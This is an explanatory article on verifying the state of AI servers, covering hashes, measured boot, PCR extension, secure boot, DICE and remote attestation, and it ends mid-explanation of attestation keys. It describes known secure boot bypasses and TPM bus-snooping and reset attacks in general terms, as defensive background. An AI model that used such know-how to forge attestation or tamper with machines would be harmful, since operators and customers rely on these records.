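# Platform integrity and verifiable system state for AI workloads

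## What it means to verify the state of a machine

A computer has platform integrity when its hardware, firmware and system software are what the people relying on it expect. The platform is everything a workload runs on, and firmware is the software stored inside a component that starts or controls that component, below the operating system. Verifying a machine's state means checking it from evidence instead of taking the operator's word for it. Engineers developed the main techniques for personal computers from the late 1990s on, and chip makers and cloud companies now apply them to the servers that run AI models.

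Suppose a law firm pastes a confidential contract into a prompt for a language model running on a rented server full of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic). By default, the firm can know very little about that server. The encrypted web connection shows that whoever answers holds the key for the provider's domain name, and it keeps outsiders from reading the prompt on the way. Beyond that, the firm has its agreement with the provider, perhaps an auditor's certificate, and the model's reply, which would look the same if somebody were copying every prompt to a second disk. Querying the server doesn't help much. A command that prints the operating system's version gets its answer from the operating system, so an attacker who has replaced the operating system controls the answer.

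The firm also cannot keep the contract encrypted while the model processes it. Running a model means multiplying inputs by the model's learned numbers, which requires the actual values, as the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic explain in their design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Methods exist for computing on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. So the contract will be readable inside a machine that the firm has never seen.

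### The layers of a machine's state

A machine's state has several layers, which change at different speeds. The lowest is the identity of the hardware, meaning which physical chips the machine contains and who made them. Next are the firmware versions and settings. The settings matter as much as the versions, since a GPU with the right firmware but its protection mode switched off is not in the state the customer wanted. Above the firmware is the loaded software: the operating system, the drivers and the program that serves the model. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make one model different from another, are a separate layer. The last layer is the current contents of memory.

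Chips, firmware, programs and weights stay unchanged long enough for someone to compare them with a reference list, but memory changes too quickly for this. Most practical evidence therefore shows what a machine loaded, and people use it, with varying justification, to infer what the machine is doing now.

In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch, the protected program is a generic loader that fetches and decrypts the model weights, and the same loader can serve many different models. A customer who has checked the loader still needs separate evidence about the weights to know which model answered.

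Firmware is the layer where outsiders tend to underestimate the amount of code. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, published in August 2026, covers a single model of AI server and lists 21 separately versioned entries, 15 for the tray that holds the motherboard and 6 for the tray that holds the GPUs. Some of them:

| Part | What it does | Firmware version |
|---|---|---|
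| BMC (baseboard management controller) | A small separate computer that administers the server, even when it is switched off | 01.01.44 |
| System BIOS | Starts the CPU, the main processor, and hands over to the operating system | 01.00.08 |
| GPU firmware | Starts and configures the GPUs | 97.10.7E.00.03 |
| NVSwitch | Carries data between GPUs | 35.2014.5112 |
| ConnectX-8 | Network card | 40.48.1132 |
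| BlueField-3 | Network card with its own processors | 32.47.1088 |
| Solid-state drives (E1.S) | Storage | F3MU111 |
| Power supply | Power | 0105 |

Updating the motherboard tray from the previous month's release takes about 1 hour 49 minutes if the operator updates one component at a time. An operator with thousands of these servers will have servers in different states for a while after each release.

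*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's vocabulary for this field. In its terms, a server like this is a composite device, which can be judged as a whole only by judging every part. Its example is a large router with many slots, where only the main slot can communicate with the outside and has to collect evidence from the others. An AI server poses the same problem with more kinds of parts, from more manufacturers.

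### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

Here, a claim about a machine's state is "verifiable" only if a party who does not control the machine can check it from evidence. An operator who logs in to its own server to inspect it has not verified the server's state for anyone else. A small amount of cryptography makes the outside check possible.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fixed-length number. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, and a tiny change to the input gives a very different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for gigabytes of code or weights. In this field, a hash of code, configuration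 or data taken for later comparison is called a measurement. A reference value is a measurement that somebody has decided in advance to accept.

A hash alone doesn't prove where it came from, because anyone can type 32 bytes into a message. A digital signature provides that proof. The signer has two mathematically linked keys and keeps the private key secret while publishing the public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the message changes.

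A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and certificates can form a chain. The manufacturer's master key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the key inside an individual chip. Someone who has stored the manufacturer's master public key in advance can use the chain to verify the key of a chip they have never encountered. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body that writes many of the standards in this area, describes this basic arrangement. A device has a unique built-in key pair and a certificate from the vendor, and someone elsewhere compares the device's signed claims with a policy.

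An attacker can still record a good report today and send it again next month, after changing the software. To prevent this, the verifier generates a new random number, called a nonce, for each request, and the machine must include it in the data it signs. The verifier can then reject an old report because it contains the wrong nonce.

Together, these pieces form remote attestation, a protocol by which a machine proves claims about its state to a remote party, using the signed measurements as evidence.

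### Five claims inside the word "verified"

People who hear that a server "passed attestation" tend to conclude more than the evidence supports. They may take it to mean that the hardware is genuine, that the server is running the expected software, that the evidence is recent, that the data is secret, or that the machine behaves correctly. A server can meet any one of these conditions and fail another.

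The certificate chain supports the claim that the hardware is genuine. A valid signature shows that the manufacturer vouched for the signing key, but it does not show where the chip is or who has physical access to it. The signature also loses its value if the key leaks, because a thief could then forge reports. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the theft of such keys among the basic risks.

To verify software, the checker compares its measurements with reference values. A match means only that the code is the same code somebody approved, and that approval may mean little. The Trusted Computing Group says a software hash becomes meaningful once it is tied to something real, such as an audit. In its example, a government compels a cloud provider to install a compromised build. The customer receives a hash that matches the provider's published value, but the match does not reveal that the build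 is compromised.

A nonce shows that the machine signed the report after the requester chose that number, but the measurements in the report can be much older. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may take measurements at startup and store them until someone requests them. A server that started in March can therefore sign a new report in June that describes its state in March.

Verifying a machine's state does not keep its data secret. A genuine server running exactly the published software may still let its administrator read the contents of memory, because ordinary system software permits that. Secrecy requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current version, in which the processor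 encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the operator's system software never holds. A TEE also needs attestation, because without it the law firm could not tell a real TEE from an ordinary program falsely identified as one.

Neither technique shows that the machine behaves correctly. The approved program may have a bug, or the approved model may give bad legal advice, and every measurement will still match. Vendors do not always make this distinction. NVIDIA describes attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". The keys and hashes support "authentic" and, as of the time of measurement, "unmodified". "Operating as intended" would need other evidence, such as testing or a proof about the code.

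### What everyone has to assume

The operating system can measure an application, a startup program can measure the operating system, and firmware can measure the startup program, but the chain ends at a circuit or read-only code that nothing measures. This component is the root of trust, and everyone has to assume it works correctly. Birkholz and colleagues use the term for components that produce no evidence about themselves, so that a manufacturer has to vouch for them. They use a separate term, trust anchor, for the manufacturer's public key, which the checking party holds.

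The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, so it depends on the claim. For the claim "the cloud company cannot read my prompt", the TCB on an ordinary rented server includes the processor, the firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one server into several virtual machines) and, in practice, every employee with an administrator's password. A TEE is meant to shrink the TCB to the processor, the TEE's firmware and the code inside the protected region, an assumption stated in *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE software for themselves.

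One of the three items, "the code inside", can be an entire operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that protecting a whole virtual machine is convenient because an attached GPU needs no special handling, but that the operating system and its services give an attacker more to target.

A "trusted" component is one whose failure can invalidate a claim about the machine's state, so designers want as few of them as possible. The term misleads newcomers because it sounds like praise. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system. Attestation provides information about trustworthiness, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the system.

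### Who wants the proof

The owner of a model wants to run it on somebody else's hardware without revealing its weights. Usually, the owner sends the weights encrypted and releases the decryption key only to a machine whose evidence passes verification. The customer wants prompts and answers to stay private, ideally from the model's owner as well as from the cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume throughout their analysis that each party treats the others as possible attackers.

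Operators want evidence partly to reassure those two and partly to manage their own machines. According to the Trusted Computing Group, attestation helps them catch counterfeit parts and confirm that a security fix has reached every machine, which matters most when the flaw itself could make a device misreport its state. Operators also know things customers can't see, such as which supplier delivered a part and which building it should be in. Unlike customers, they worry about false failures, because AI clusters are expensive and have almost no spare parts running, so a false failure can condemn hardware worth millions. An operator will want a check that rarely fails good machines, while a customer with a secret contract would rather have it fail too often.

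A regulator might instead ask which model a company is running, or on how many chips. Here the regulator is inspecting the machine's owner, who has physical control of the hardware and may have a reason to cheat. This makes it the hardest setting for everything described so far.

### From secure startup to confidential GPUs

Most of the ideas were in place before anybody applied them to AI. In *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996) described AEGIS, a system for the IBM personal computer. They had noticed that researchers spent great effort on secure operating systems and hardly any on the code that starts them. Designers usually declared this startup code part of the trusted computing base (TCB). They thought this was unnecessary and gave users "a false sense of security".

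AEGIS divided startup into levels, from a small trusted section of the BIOS (level 0) through the rest of the BIOS, the expansion cards and the boot blocks to the operating system (level 4). Before each level handed over control, it hashed the code of the next and checked the result against a stored signature. In the ideal case the rule is

$$I_0 = \text{True}, \qquad I_{i+1} = I_i \wedge V_i(L_{i+1})$$

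where $I_i$ is the integrity of level $i$, $L_{i+1}$ is the code of the next level, and $V_i$ is the check that level $i$ performs on it. A level is sound only if the level below is sound and the check succeeds. If a check failed, AEGIS fetched a good copy from a memory card or a trusted computer on the network and restarted. The authors estimated the added startup time at 0.1665 seconds, using benchmarks for a 90 MHz Pentium.

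The formula also shows the limits of AEGIS. $I_0 = \text{True}$ is an assumption that represents the root of trust. $V$ only compares code with a signature, so flawed code passes if its signature is valid. The checks determined what the PC would run, but they left no signed record for anyone elsewhere.

Producing such a record became an industry project in October 1999, when Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance. Their press release, *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join* (1999), is mostly about online commerce, but it also promises work on checking the BIOS, the boot record and the operating system, and on supplying "platform integrity information". It includes a supportive quote from David Farber, who co-wrote the AEGIS paper. The Trusted Computing Group took over in April 2003 and planned to adopt the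 alliance's specifications, as Fisher (2003) reported in *Trusted Computing Group Forms*.

This work produced the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or firmware component that stores measurements in special registers and signs statements about them. *History of the TPM* dates the first widely deployed version, 1.1b, to 2003. Its successor was included in most new PCs from 2005 and began to appear in servers around 2008.

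A TPM can report which operating system started, but that operating system still has full access to everything in memory. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), whose design was published in 2013, isolates a piece of one application, called an enclave, even from a malicious operating system. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) explains that an SGX report shows that the measured code is running in an enclave on a genuine Intel processor. However, programmers had to adapt their software to the enclave. Confidential virtual machines removed this requirement by putting a whole virtual machine inside the TEE, so existing software could run unchanged. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) dates AMD's version, SEV-SNP, to 2020 and Intel's, TDX, to 2021.

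Earlier TEEs left out the GPU, which does most of the computation in AI workloads. NVIDIA's H100 brought TEE support to the GPU, and *PAL\*M* (2026) notes that this could allow heavy jobs such as model training to run inside a protected environment. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat called it the first platform to extend this protection across a whole rack, including the links between GPUs.

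These machines still have a TPM. The DGX B300's, for example, has its own entry in the firmware list. In March 2026, the TPM specification added signature and encryption methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) presents this as the start of a long migration. Most signing keys in TPMs already deployed in servers use the older methods.

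## How measured boot records what a machine started

Measured boot keeps the record that AEGIS lacked. Each stage hashes the next one's code, stores the hash in the TPM and then runs the code, whether or not it is approved. A typical TPM has 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs) for this purpose. Each register holds only one hash-sized value, but one startup can produce more than a hundred measurements, so the TPM has to combine them.

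### From power-on to the kernel

When a server powers on, the processor starts by running code at a fixed location. This code takes the first measurement, so engineers call it the root of trust for measurement. Trusted Firmware-A's *Measured Boot Design* describes startup firmware for Arm processors in which nobody can alter the first stage, so the design treats that stage as trusted and leaves it out of the record.

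Most servers with Intel or AMD processors use firmware that follows UEFI, the industry standard that replaced the old BIOS. The US National Security Agency lists six phases of a UEFI startup in the NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025). With measurement added, they run roughly as follows:

1. The earliest firmware initialises the processor and other basic hardware.
2. The next phase sets up memory and hashes the rest of the firmware.
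3. The driver phase starts storage, graphics and network devices. If a plug-in card carries its own startup code, the firmware hashes that code before running it.
4. The firmware selects a disk and hashes the bootloader it finds there.
5. The bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel and its initial files, a small temporary file system that the kernel needs before it can open the real disk.
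6. The kernel starts.

Each hash reaches the TPM before the corresponding code runs. A malicious bootloader can do anything once it has control, but its own hash is already in the TPM.

### The extend rule

Yao and Zimmer (2020), in *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation*, give the rule by which a TPM combines measurements:

$$\text{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\text{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

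Here $m$ is the new measurement, $\|$ joins two values end to end, and $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256. Engineers call this operation extending the PCR. The TPM has no command that writes a chosen value into a startup PCR, and these registers return to their initial values only when the TPM resets, which normally happens when the whole machine resets.

A toy version with small numbers shows the effect. Let

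$$H(a, b) = (31a + 17b + 7) \bmod 997$$

where "mod 997" means the remainder after division by 997. This function is insecure and only makes the arithmetic easy. The register starts at 0, and the firmware, bootloader and kernel have the measurements 120, 45 and 300:

$$H(0, 120) = 53, \qquad H(53, 45) = 421, \qquad H(421, 300) = 212$$

If an attacker modifies the bootloader and its measurement becomes 46, the register ends at 739 instead of 212. If the machine records the same three measurements with the last two swapped, the register ends at 652. The order matters because each step multiplies the old value by 31 and the new measurement by 17.

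With the toy function, the attacker with the modified bootloader could get the register back to 212 by supplying a final measurement of 269 instead of 300. This makes the function insecure, and SHA-256 has no such known weakness. Software can always add more entries but cannot remove any.

The TPM accepts whatever hash the software sends without checking where it came from, so the record can be trusted only as much as the code that took the measurements.

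### The event log

A final PCR value shows very little by itself, so the firmware and bootloader also write an event log, an ordered list that gives the PCR number, a hash and a short description for each measurement. The log sits in ordinary memory, where an attacker could edit it. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* quotes the standard explanation that nobody should trust the log alone, but that the PCRs can be used to validate it.

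To validate a log, a checker replays it. The checker takes the register's initial value, applies the extend rule to each entry in order and compares the result with the real PCR. Suppose the machine in the toy example ran the modified bootloader and the attacker then changed 46 to 45 in the log. The replay gives 212, but the TPM holds 739. (A checker elsewhere needs the TPM's signature on the PCR values before making this comparison.)

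The documentation of strongSwan, an open-source program for encrypted network connections, includes a complete log from an Intel machine running Ubuntu Linux. The log, in *PCR Boot Events*, has 136 entries that extend a PCR and three that only supply information. The table below counts the entries for each PCR. Its descriptions mostly follow the UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, which lists the PCRs that each Linux component uses.

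| PCR | Main contents | Entries in the strongSwan log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Core firmware code | 8 |
| 1 | Firmware settings and hardware configuration | 19 |
| 2 | Code from plug-in cards and other added drivers | 10 |
| 3 | Data and settings for that code | 1 |
| 4 | Bootloader and the programs it starts | 6 |
| 5 | Disk partition table and bootloader settings | 2 |
| 6 | Reserved for the manufacturer | 1 |
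| 7 | Secure boot state and certificates | 9 |
| 8 | Commands run by the GRUB bootloader, including the kernel's options | 67 |
| 9 | Files that GRUB read, including the kernel and initial files | 11 |
| 14 | Extra certificates and hashes for Linux secure boot | 2 |

PCRs 3 and 6 ended with the same value because each had received only one entry, the same four-byte separator, which marks the end of the firmware's measurements.

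Almost half the entries are GRUB commands, and many have nothing to do with security. One sets the menu's colours to white on black, and another sets its timeout to 10 seconds. Changing the timeout to 5 seconds would produce a completely different PCR 8 value, and a verifier would need the log to see that the change was harmless.

One of the informational entries affects the replay. It gives the TPM's "startup locality" as 3, so PCR 0 starts at 3 instead of 0 under the TPM standard. A checker who ignored this entry would reject an accurate log.

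The allocation also varies between machines. coreboot, an open-source alternative to vendors' firmware, records nearly all firmware code in PCR 2 and leaves PCRs 4 to 7 empty, according to its *Measured Boot* documentation. Even machines that follow the standard allocation differ in what they record. Yao and Zimmer say that firmware must leave out of its measurements anything that changes between startups, such as the clock or fan speed, and anything that identifies a particular machine, such as a serial number. But the UAPI Group notes that PCR 1 typically contains serial numbers. When it does, two identical servers with identical settings will have different values in PCR 1.

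### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot acts at many of the same points in startup as measured boot, but it blocks code rather than recording it. Before running a program, UEFI firmware checks it against a deny list called DBX and then an allow list called DB. Both lists can contain certificates and individual hashes. The firmware blocks anything that matches DBX or doesn't match DB. Another set of certificates, the key exchange keys (KEK), determines who may change the two lists, and the hardware vendor's platform key determines who may change the KEK. Most owners accept Microsoft's decisions about which bootloaders belong on the lists.

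If an attacker replaces the kernel with a modified copy that has no valid signature, a machine with only secure boot won't start it, while a machine with only measured boot will start it and record a different hash. If the attacker instead installs an old bootloader with a valid signature and a known flaw, secure boot lets it run unless somebody has added it to the deny list. Measured boot records a hash that differs from the current bootloader's, but someone still has to notice the difference.

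Secure boot may be off even on a machine with a TPM or an encrypted disk, though the NSA says some administrators assume that either one means it is on. Google Cloud's Shielded VMs, for instance, are virtual machines that come with a virtual TPM, but Google does not enable secure boot on them by default. Even when secure boot is on, some firmware skips checking frequently used or unchanged programs to start faster.

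During measured boot, firmware measures the secure boot keys and lists into PCR 7, so someone who checks this register can learn whether secure boot was on and which certificates the machine accepted. Secure boot alone cannot prove this to anyone outside the machine.

### Sealing a secret to a machine's state

A TPM can also use the PCRs without an outside checker. In a process called sealing, software gives the TPM a secret, usually a disk encryption key, and a condition on certain PCRs. The TPM returns an encrypted object that only it can open, and only when the PCRs meet the condition. In the toy example, a key sealed to the value 212 would stay locked on the machine with the modified bootloader, whose register holds 739. A server could seal the key to a disk of model weights so that a thief who took only the disk couldn't read them.

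Sealing needs predictable measurements. The UAPI Group calls it a forward-looking use of PCRs because someone has to calculate the acceptable value in advance. In attestation, a verifier checks the values afterwards and can handle almost any that the log accounts for. PCR 8 in the strongSwan log would be a poor choice for sealing a disk key, since changing the menu colour would prevent the disk from unlocking. PCR 0 changes with every firmware update. An administrator can avoid some of these problems by sealing to a public key instead of a fixed value. The TPM then accepts any PCR state that the holder of the matching private key has signed.

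The extend rule can also limit when the TPM releases a secret. systemd, the software that manages startup on many Linux systems, extends PCR 11 with the words "enter-initrd" and "leave-initrd" as the machine enters and leaves its temporary file system. The TPM releases a key sealed to the state between those two measurements only during that part of startup. After "leave-initrd", no program can restore the earlier value until the machine restarts, so even an intruder with full administrator rights cannot make the TPM release the key again before then, though the intruder could still steal a copy left in memory.

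### Dynamic roots of trust

Everything so far depends on a static root of trust, which runs once, at power-on. The chain from there to the kernel is long and includes all the firmware. Some processors can start a second, shorter chain later. Intel's SENTER instruction puts the processor into a known state and makes it measure a chosen piece of code before running it. AMD's equivalent is SKINIT. The processor can do this at any time and more than once between restarts. In this case, coreboot calls the processor itself the root of trust.

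The new measurements go into PCRs 17 to 22. Ordinary software must not be able to reset these registers, or it could imitate a dynamic launch. The TPM therefore assigns privilege levels, called localities, to the commands it receives. Hardware on the motherboard is meant to grant the higher levels only after a genuine launch. On the strongSwan machine, PCRs 17 to 22 contained only ones, as they do when no dynamic launch has taken place.

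A dynamic launch lets a checker disregard much of the firmware that ran earlier, but not all of it. On Intel and AMD machines, some firmware stays in memory and can interrupt the operating system at any time to run in system management mode. Unless something else confines that code, it remains in the trusted computing base (TCB).

### DICE for devices without a TPM

Most other server parts that run firmware, such as network cards and storage controllers, have no TPM. The Trusted Computing Group publishes a scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) for these parts. It needs one random secret per chip, installed during manufacture, and a small amount of code that nobody can change.

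When the device resets, the fixed code hashes the first layer of firmware, $L_0$, and combines the hash with the chip's secret $S$. Each layer then does the same for the next:

$$C_0 = F(S, H(L_0)), \qquad C_{i+1} = F(C_i, H(L_{i+1}))$$

$F$ is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from $C_0$ to $S$. The fixed code passes only $C_0$ to $L_0$ and blocks all access to $S$ until the next reset. Every later layer erases its own value before it hands over control.

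The formula has the same form as the extend rule, but it starts from a secret instead of a public value. A PCR's contents are not secret, and a TPM must sign them before they can serve as proof. Here, each layer derives a signing key from its own secret value $C_i$, so modified firmware gets different keys and cannot sign as the approved version. Each layer can also issue a certificate for the next layer's key that includes the next layer's measurement, so an outside verifier can check the chain of certificates.

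A legitimate update to $L_0$ changes every key above it, so designers usually keep $L_0$ very small to make updates rare. The same change of keys lets the device recover from some leaks. If a flaw in $L_0$ reveals $C_0$, an attacker can imitate the flawed version, but the corrected version gets a new $C_0$ that the attacker cannot calculate.

### Missing measurements and a faulty first stage

If firmware skips a measurement, the PCRs and the log still match, because neither contains the missing item. systemd's developers found that many machines don't measure SMBIOS data, a set of tables that give the operating system information about the machine. One of these tables can also carry login credentials and other settings that change how Linux starts. On those machines, anyone who controlled the tables could change them without affecting the PCRs. systemd now measures three of the tables itself,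 a step its documentation describes as, strictly speaking, redundant.

Some firmware leaves out the separators at the end of its measurements, and some doesn't use the TPM at all. If a PCR still has its initial value when the operating system starts, malicious software can extend it with a list of approved measurements copied from a healthy machine. systemd therefore adds its own separator, the string "os-separator", to most of the startup PCRs. This distinguishes firmware entries from later ones, but it can't supply measurements the firmware never took.

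A faulty first stage is worse, since it can falsify every later measurement. In coreboot's basic arrangement, the first block of firmware measures itself, so an attacker who replaces that block can make it send the hash of the original. In many configurations, coreboot also keeps its first measurements in memory until the TPM is ready, which gives early code a chance to alter them.

Processor makers responded by checking the first block in hardware. In Intel's version, Boot Guard, the processor validates a small Intel-signed module, which then validates the first block. Some machines appear to use a mode in which this module also takes the first measurement. The first extended entry in the strongSwan log is described as "Boot Guard Measured S-CRTM", where S-CRTM is the standard term for the static root's code, and Intel lists Boot Guard measurements among the contents of PCR 0. Coreboot's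 statement that Intel designed this mode but it was "never deployed" is therefore too sweeping. Whether a particular server uses the mode depends on its manufacturer's configuration.

### Signed bootloaders with known flaws

Attackers have often bypassed secure boot with software that Microsoft had signed. BlackLotus, malware that loads before the operating system, exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader. According to the NSA, an infected machine still reported secure boot as active and enforcing. Many machines could not block every vulnerable bootloader because the memory they reserve for the deny list was too small to hold all the hashes.

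CVE-2024-7344 was a flaw in Reloader, a signed program that came with several system recovery products. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-7344* explains that Reloader would run unsigned software from a fixed location on the disk. ESET (2025), the security company that found the flaw, announced it on January 16, 2025, two days after Microsoft revoked the affected programs. An attacker can still exploit the flaw on any machine with an outdated deny list, even one that has never used Reloader, by bringing a copy of the program.

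A larger case followed in 2026, when ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) described 11 old versions of shim, the small Microsoft-signed program that lets Linux start under secure boot. All still had valid signatures despite flaws known for up to a decade, and most would start old, equally vulnerable copies of GRUB. ESET reported them in February, and Microsoft revoked them on June 9. Schneier's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) included the assessment that secure boot had been trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years. To use the bypass, an attacker still needs enough access to change what the machine starts, either as an administrator or in person.

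Hardware vendors have also introduced weaknesses. Gigabyte, a motherboard maker, promised to withdraw a signed firmware-update tool whose options allowed a bypass, according to a security notice by Sarvepalli (2026). In September, CERT/CC warned in *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass* (2026) about a diagnostic command shell that some manufacturers leave in their firmware. An attacker who can edit the list of startup options may be able to launch the shell even with secure boot on.

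Measured boot partly helps in these cases, because the firmware records the old shim's hash in PCR 4 before running it, and no exploit can remove that hash afterwards. Once the exploit has control, however, it can extend the later PCRs with approved measurements and start different software. The record is reliable only up to and including the vulnerable shim, so a checker has to recognise that shim's hash as bad. PCR 7 may not reveal the old shim, because it identifies the certificate that approved a program, and old and new shims can share a certificate. An attacker who boots the old shim may therefore be able to unseal a disk key sealed only to PCR 7.

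### The 2026 certificate expiry

Microsoft's three original secure boot certificates dated from 2011 and expired in 2026. According to *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026* (Hicks, 2025), a guide for administrators that was later updated, the certificate that authorises changes to the lists expired on June 24, the one for third-party bootloaders such as shim on June 27, and the one for Windows itself on October 19. Their replacements date from 2023.

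Machines without the replacement certificates still start. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says they also still receive ordinary Windows updates, but not new deny-list entries or fixes for the Windows bootloader. Without these, they gradually become easier to attack. The expiry also did not disable the old shims. The Hacker News (2026) reported ESET's warning that firmware keeps accepting bootloaders signed with an expired certificate until somebody revokes them by hash.

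Installing the new certificates changes what the firmware measures, although the expiry of the old ones does not. The new certificates go into the measured lists, so PCR 7 has a new value at the next startup, and any secret sealed to the old value stays locked. Google Cloud tells customers to unseal or back up such secrets before the update and seal them again afterwards. A Windows machine that uses BitLocker disk encryption may stop at startup until someone enters its recovery key. Citrix, which sells software for running fleets of virtual machines, says Windows Hello logins and Microsoft's Device Health Attestation can also stop working.

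Secure boot blocks a bootloader signed only with a 2023 certificate if the machine doesn't have that certificate yet, so the certificate must be installed first. The same failure can happen long after a successful update. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) describes machines that no longer start because someone reset the firmware to factory settings, which removed the new certificate. Old copies of virtual machines can also bring the problem back. For Azure confidential virtual machines created before April 2024, Microsoft's *Secure Boot update from 2011 to 2023 certificates* tells customers to start each saved copy, update it and save it again.

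A legitimate security update at first looks like tampering to anyone who checks PCR 7 across a large fleet. They can use the event log to tell the two apart, because it lists the contents of the certificate databases.

### Attacks on a separate TPM chip

In many machines, the TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard that receives commands over a few exposed wires. Someone who opens the case can attach a probe to those wires. If the software does not encrypt its exchange with the TPM, the probe can read a disk key as the TPM unseals it. A more elaborate device can intercept and change the traffic. In the toy example, it could change the firmware's measurement from 46 to 45 before it reaches the TPM.

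An attacker can also reset the TPM by pulling its reset wire to ground. The TPM restarts while the processor keeps running, and the PCRs return to their initial values. Malicious software that already controls the machine then extends them with the measurements of a normal startup. It sends 120, 45 and 300, and the register shows 212, regardless of what is running. The attacker can copy these measurements from a healthy machine's event log, which lists them in order.

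The Linux kernel's *Trusted Platform Module documentation* covers snooping on this traffic, altering it, and PCR integrity. Linux can encrypt and authenticate its exchanges with the TPM. It also derives a key from a random value that the TPM replaces every time it restarts, so a change in the key after startup indicates that somebody reset the TPM. These protections begin only when the kernel starts. On most machines, the firmware sends its earlier measurements unprotected, and an attacker can alter them on the wires to the TPM.

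A TPM built into the processor has no exposed wires, which makes these attacks much harder, but its security then depends on the processor's firmware. Requiring a PIN before the TPM unseals a key also stops a thief who has only the machine. Neither measure gives much protection to a customer who distrusts the data centre's operator, because the operator chooses the hardware, can open the case and would know the PIN.

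## How remote attestation proves the record to someone else

Suppose a company has copied its encrypted model weights onto a rented server and will send the decryption key only if that server started the approved software. The server's TPM holds the record, but the company can't read a TPM over the network and has no reason to trust software on the server to report the record accurately. In remote attestation, the TPM signs the record. The company then has to check that the signature came from a real TPM, that the record is recent and acceptable, and that its connection ends at the machine the record describes. In 2026, researchers showed that several working systems got the last check wrong.

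### Roles and message patterns

RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, prescribes no message format. Instead, Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among seven roles:

| Role | What it does | In the company's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The rented server |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues a signed result | A checking service |
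| Relying party | Acts on the result | The key server, which holds the decryption key |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs | The TPM's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to accept | The firmware vendor and whoever built the operating system |
| Verifier owner | Sets the policy for judging evidence | The company's security team |
| Relying party owner | Sets the policy for acting on results | The same team |

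One organisation can take several roles, and the same program can be both verifier and relying party. In one of the architecture's examples, a manufacturer sells devices that use a machine-learning model and wants to hide the model even from the devices' owners. Each device attests to the manufacturer's service, which then releases the model or a key to decrypt it.

There are two policies because the key server still has to decide how to act on the verifier's result. For example, the verifier might report that the TPM is genuine and the firmware is one release behind. The key server could then release the key for a small test model but withhold the key for the company's most valuable model.

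The key server has to trust the verifier, since a compromised verifier can approve anything. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can first demand evidence from the verifier and evaluate it itself. That helps, but somebody still has to run the first check on a machine they trust for reasons other than attestation.

The architecture describes two main routes for the messages. In the passport pattern, the rented server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and forwards it to the key server. In the background-check pattern, the rented server sends its evidence to the key server, which passes it to the verifier and waits for an answer.

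A passport suits a server that deals with many relying parties, because each needs only the verifier's public key and a single format. But a server could obtain a passport, restart with different software and still present the old passport, unless the relying party sets a short expiry. A background check can use new evidence for every request, but the verifier must be online each time. It also exposes the evidence to the relying party, and a list of firmware versions would help an attacker choose which known flaws to try.

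A nonce can show that evidence is recent. So can a signed timestamp, though many TEEs have no trusted clock of their own. For a large fleet, a central service can broadcast a changing identifier that every machine includes in its evidence, so the verifier doesn't have to track a nonce for each machine. With all three methods, a machine's state can still change just after it signs the evidence.

### The endorsement key and the attestation key

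A TPM's signed report, called a quote, proves nothing unless the signing key is inside a TPM. Each TPM derives an endorsement key (EK) from a secret seed it contains, and the manufacturer normally issues a certificate that identifies the EK's public half as belonging to a genuine TPM.

The TPM normally signs quotes with separate attestation keys (AKs) that it generates, not with the EK. The EK usually stays the same for the life of the chip, so any two services that saw its signature could tell they were dealing with the same machine. The standard EK therefore only decrypts.

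An AK is a restricted key. The TPM starts every statement it generates with a fixed four-byte marker, and it will not sign outside data that begins with that marker with an AK. Without this rule, malicious software could write a false quote containing a healthy machine's PCR values and have the TPM sign it.

The AK usually has no certificate from the manufacturer, however. An attacker could generate a signing key in ordinary software, send it with a real TPM's EK certificate and claim that both keys belong to one chip. The verifier can test this claim with a procedure called credential activation:

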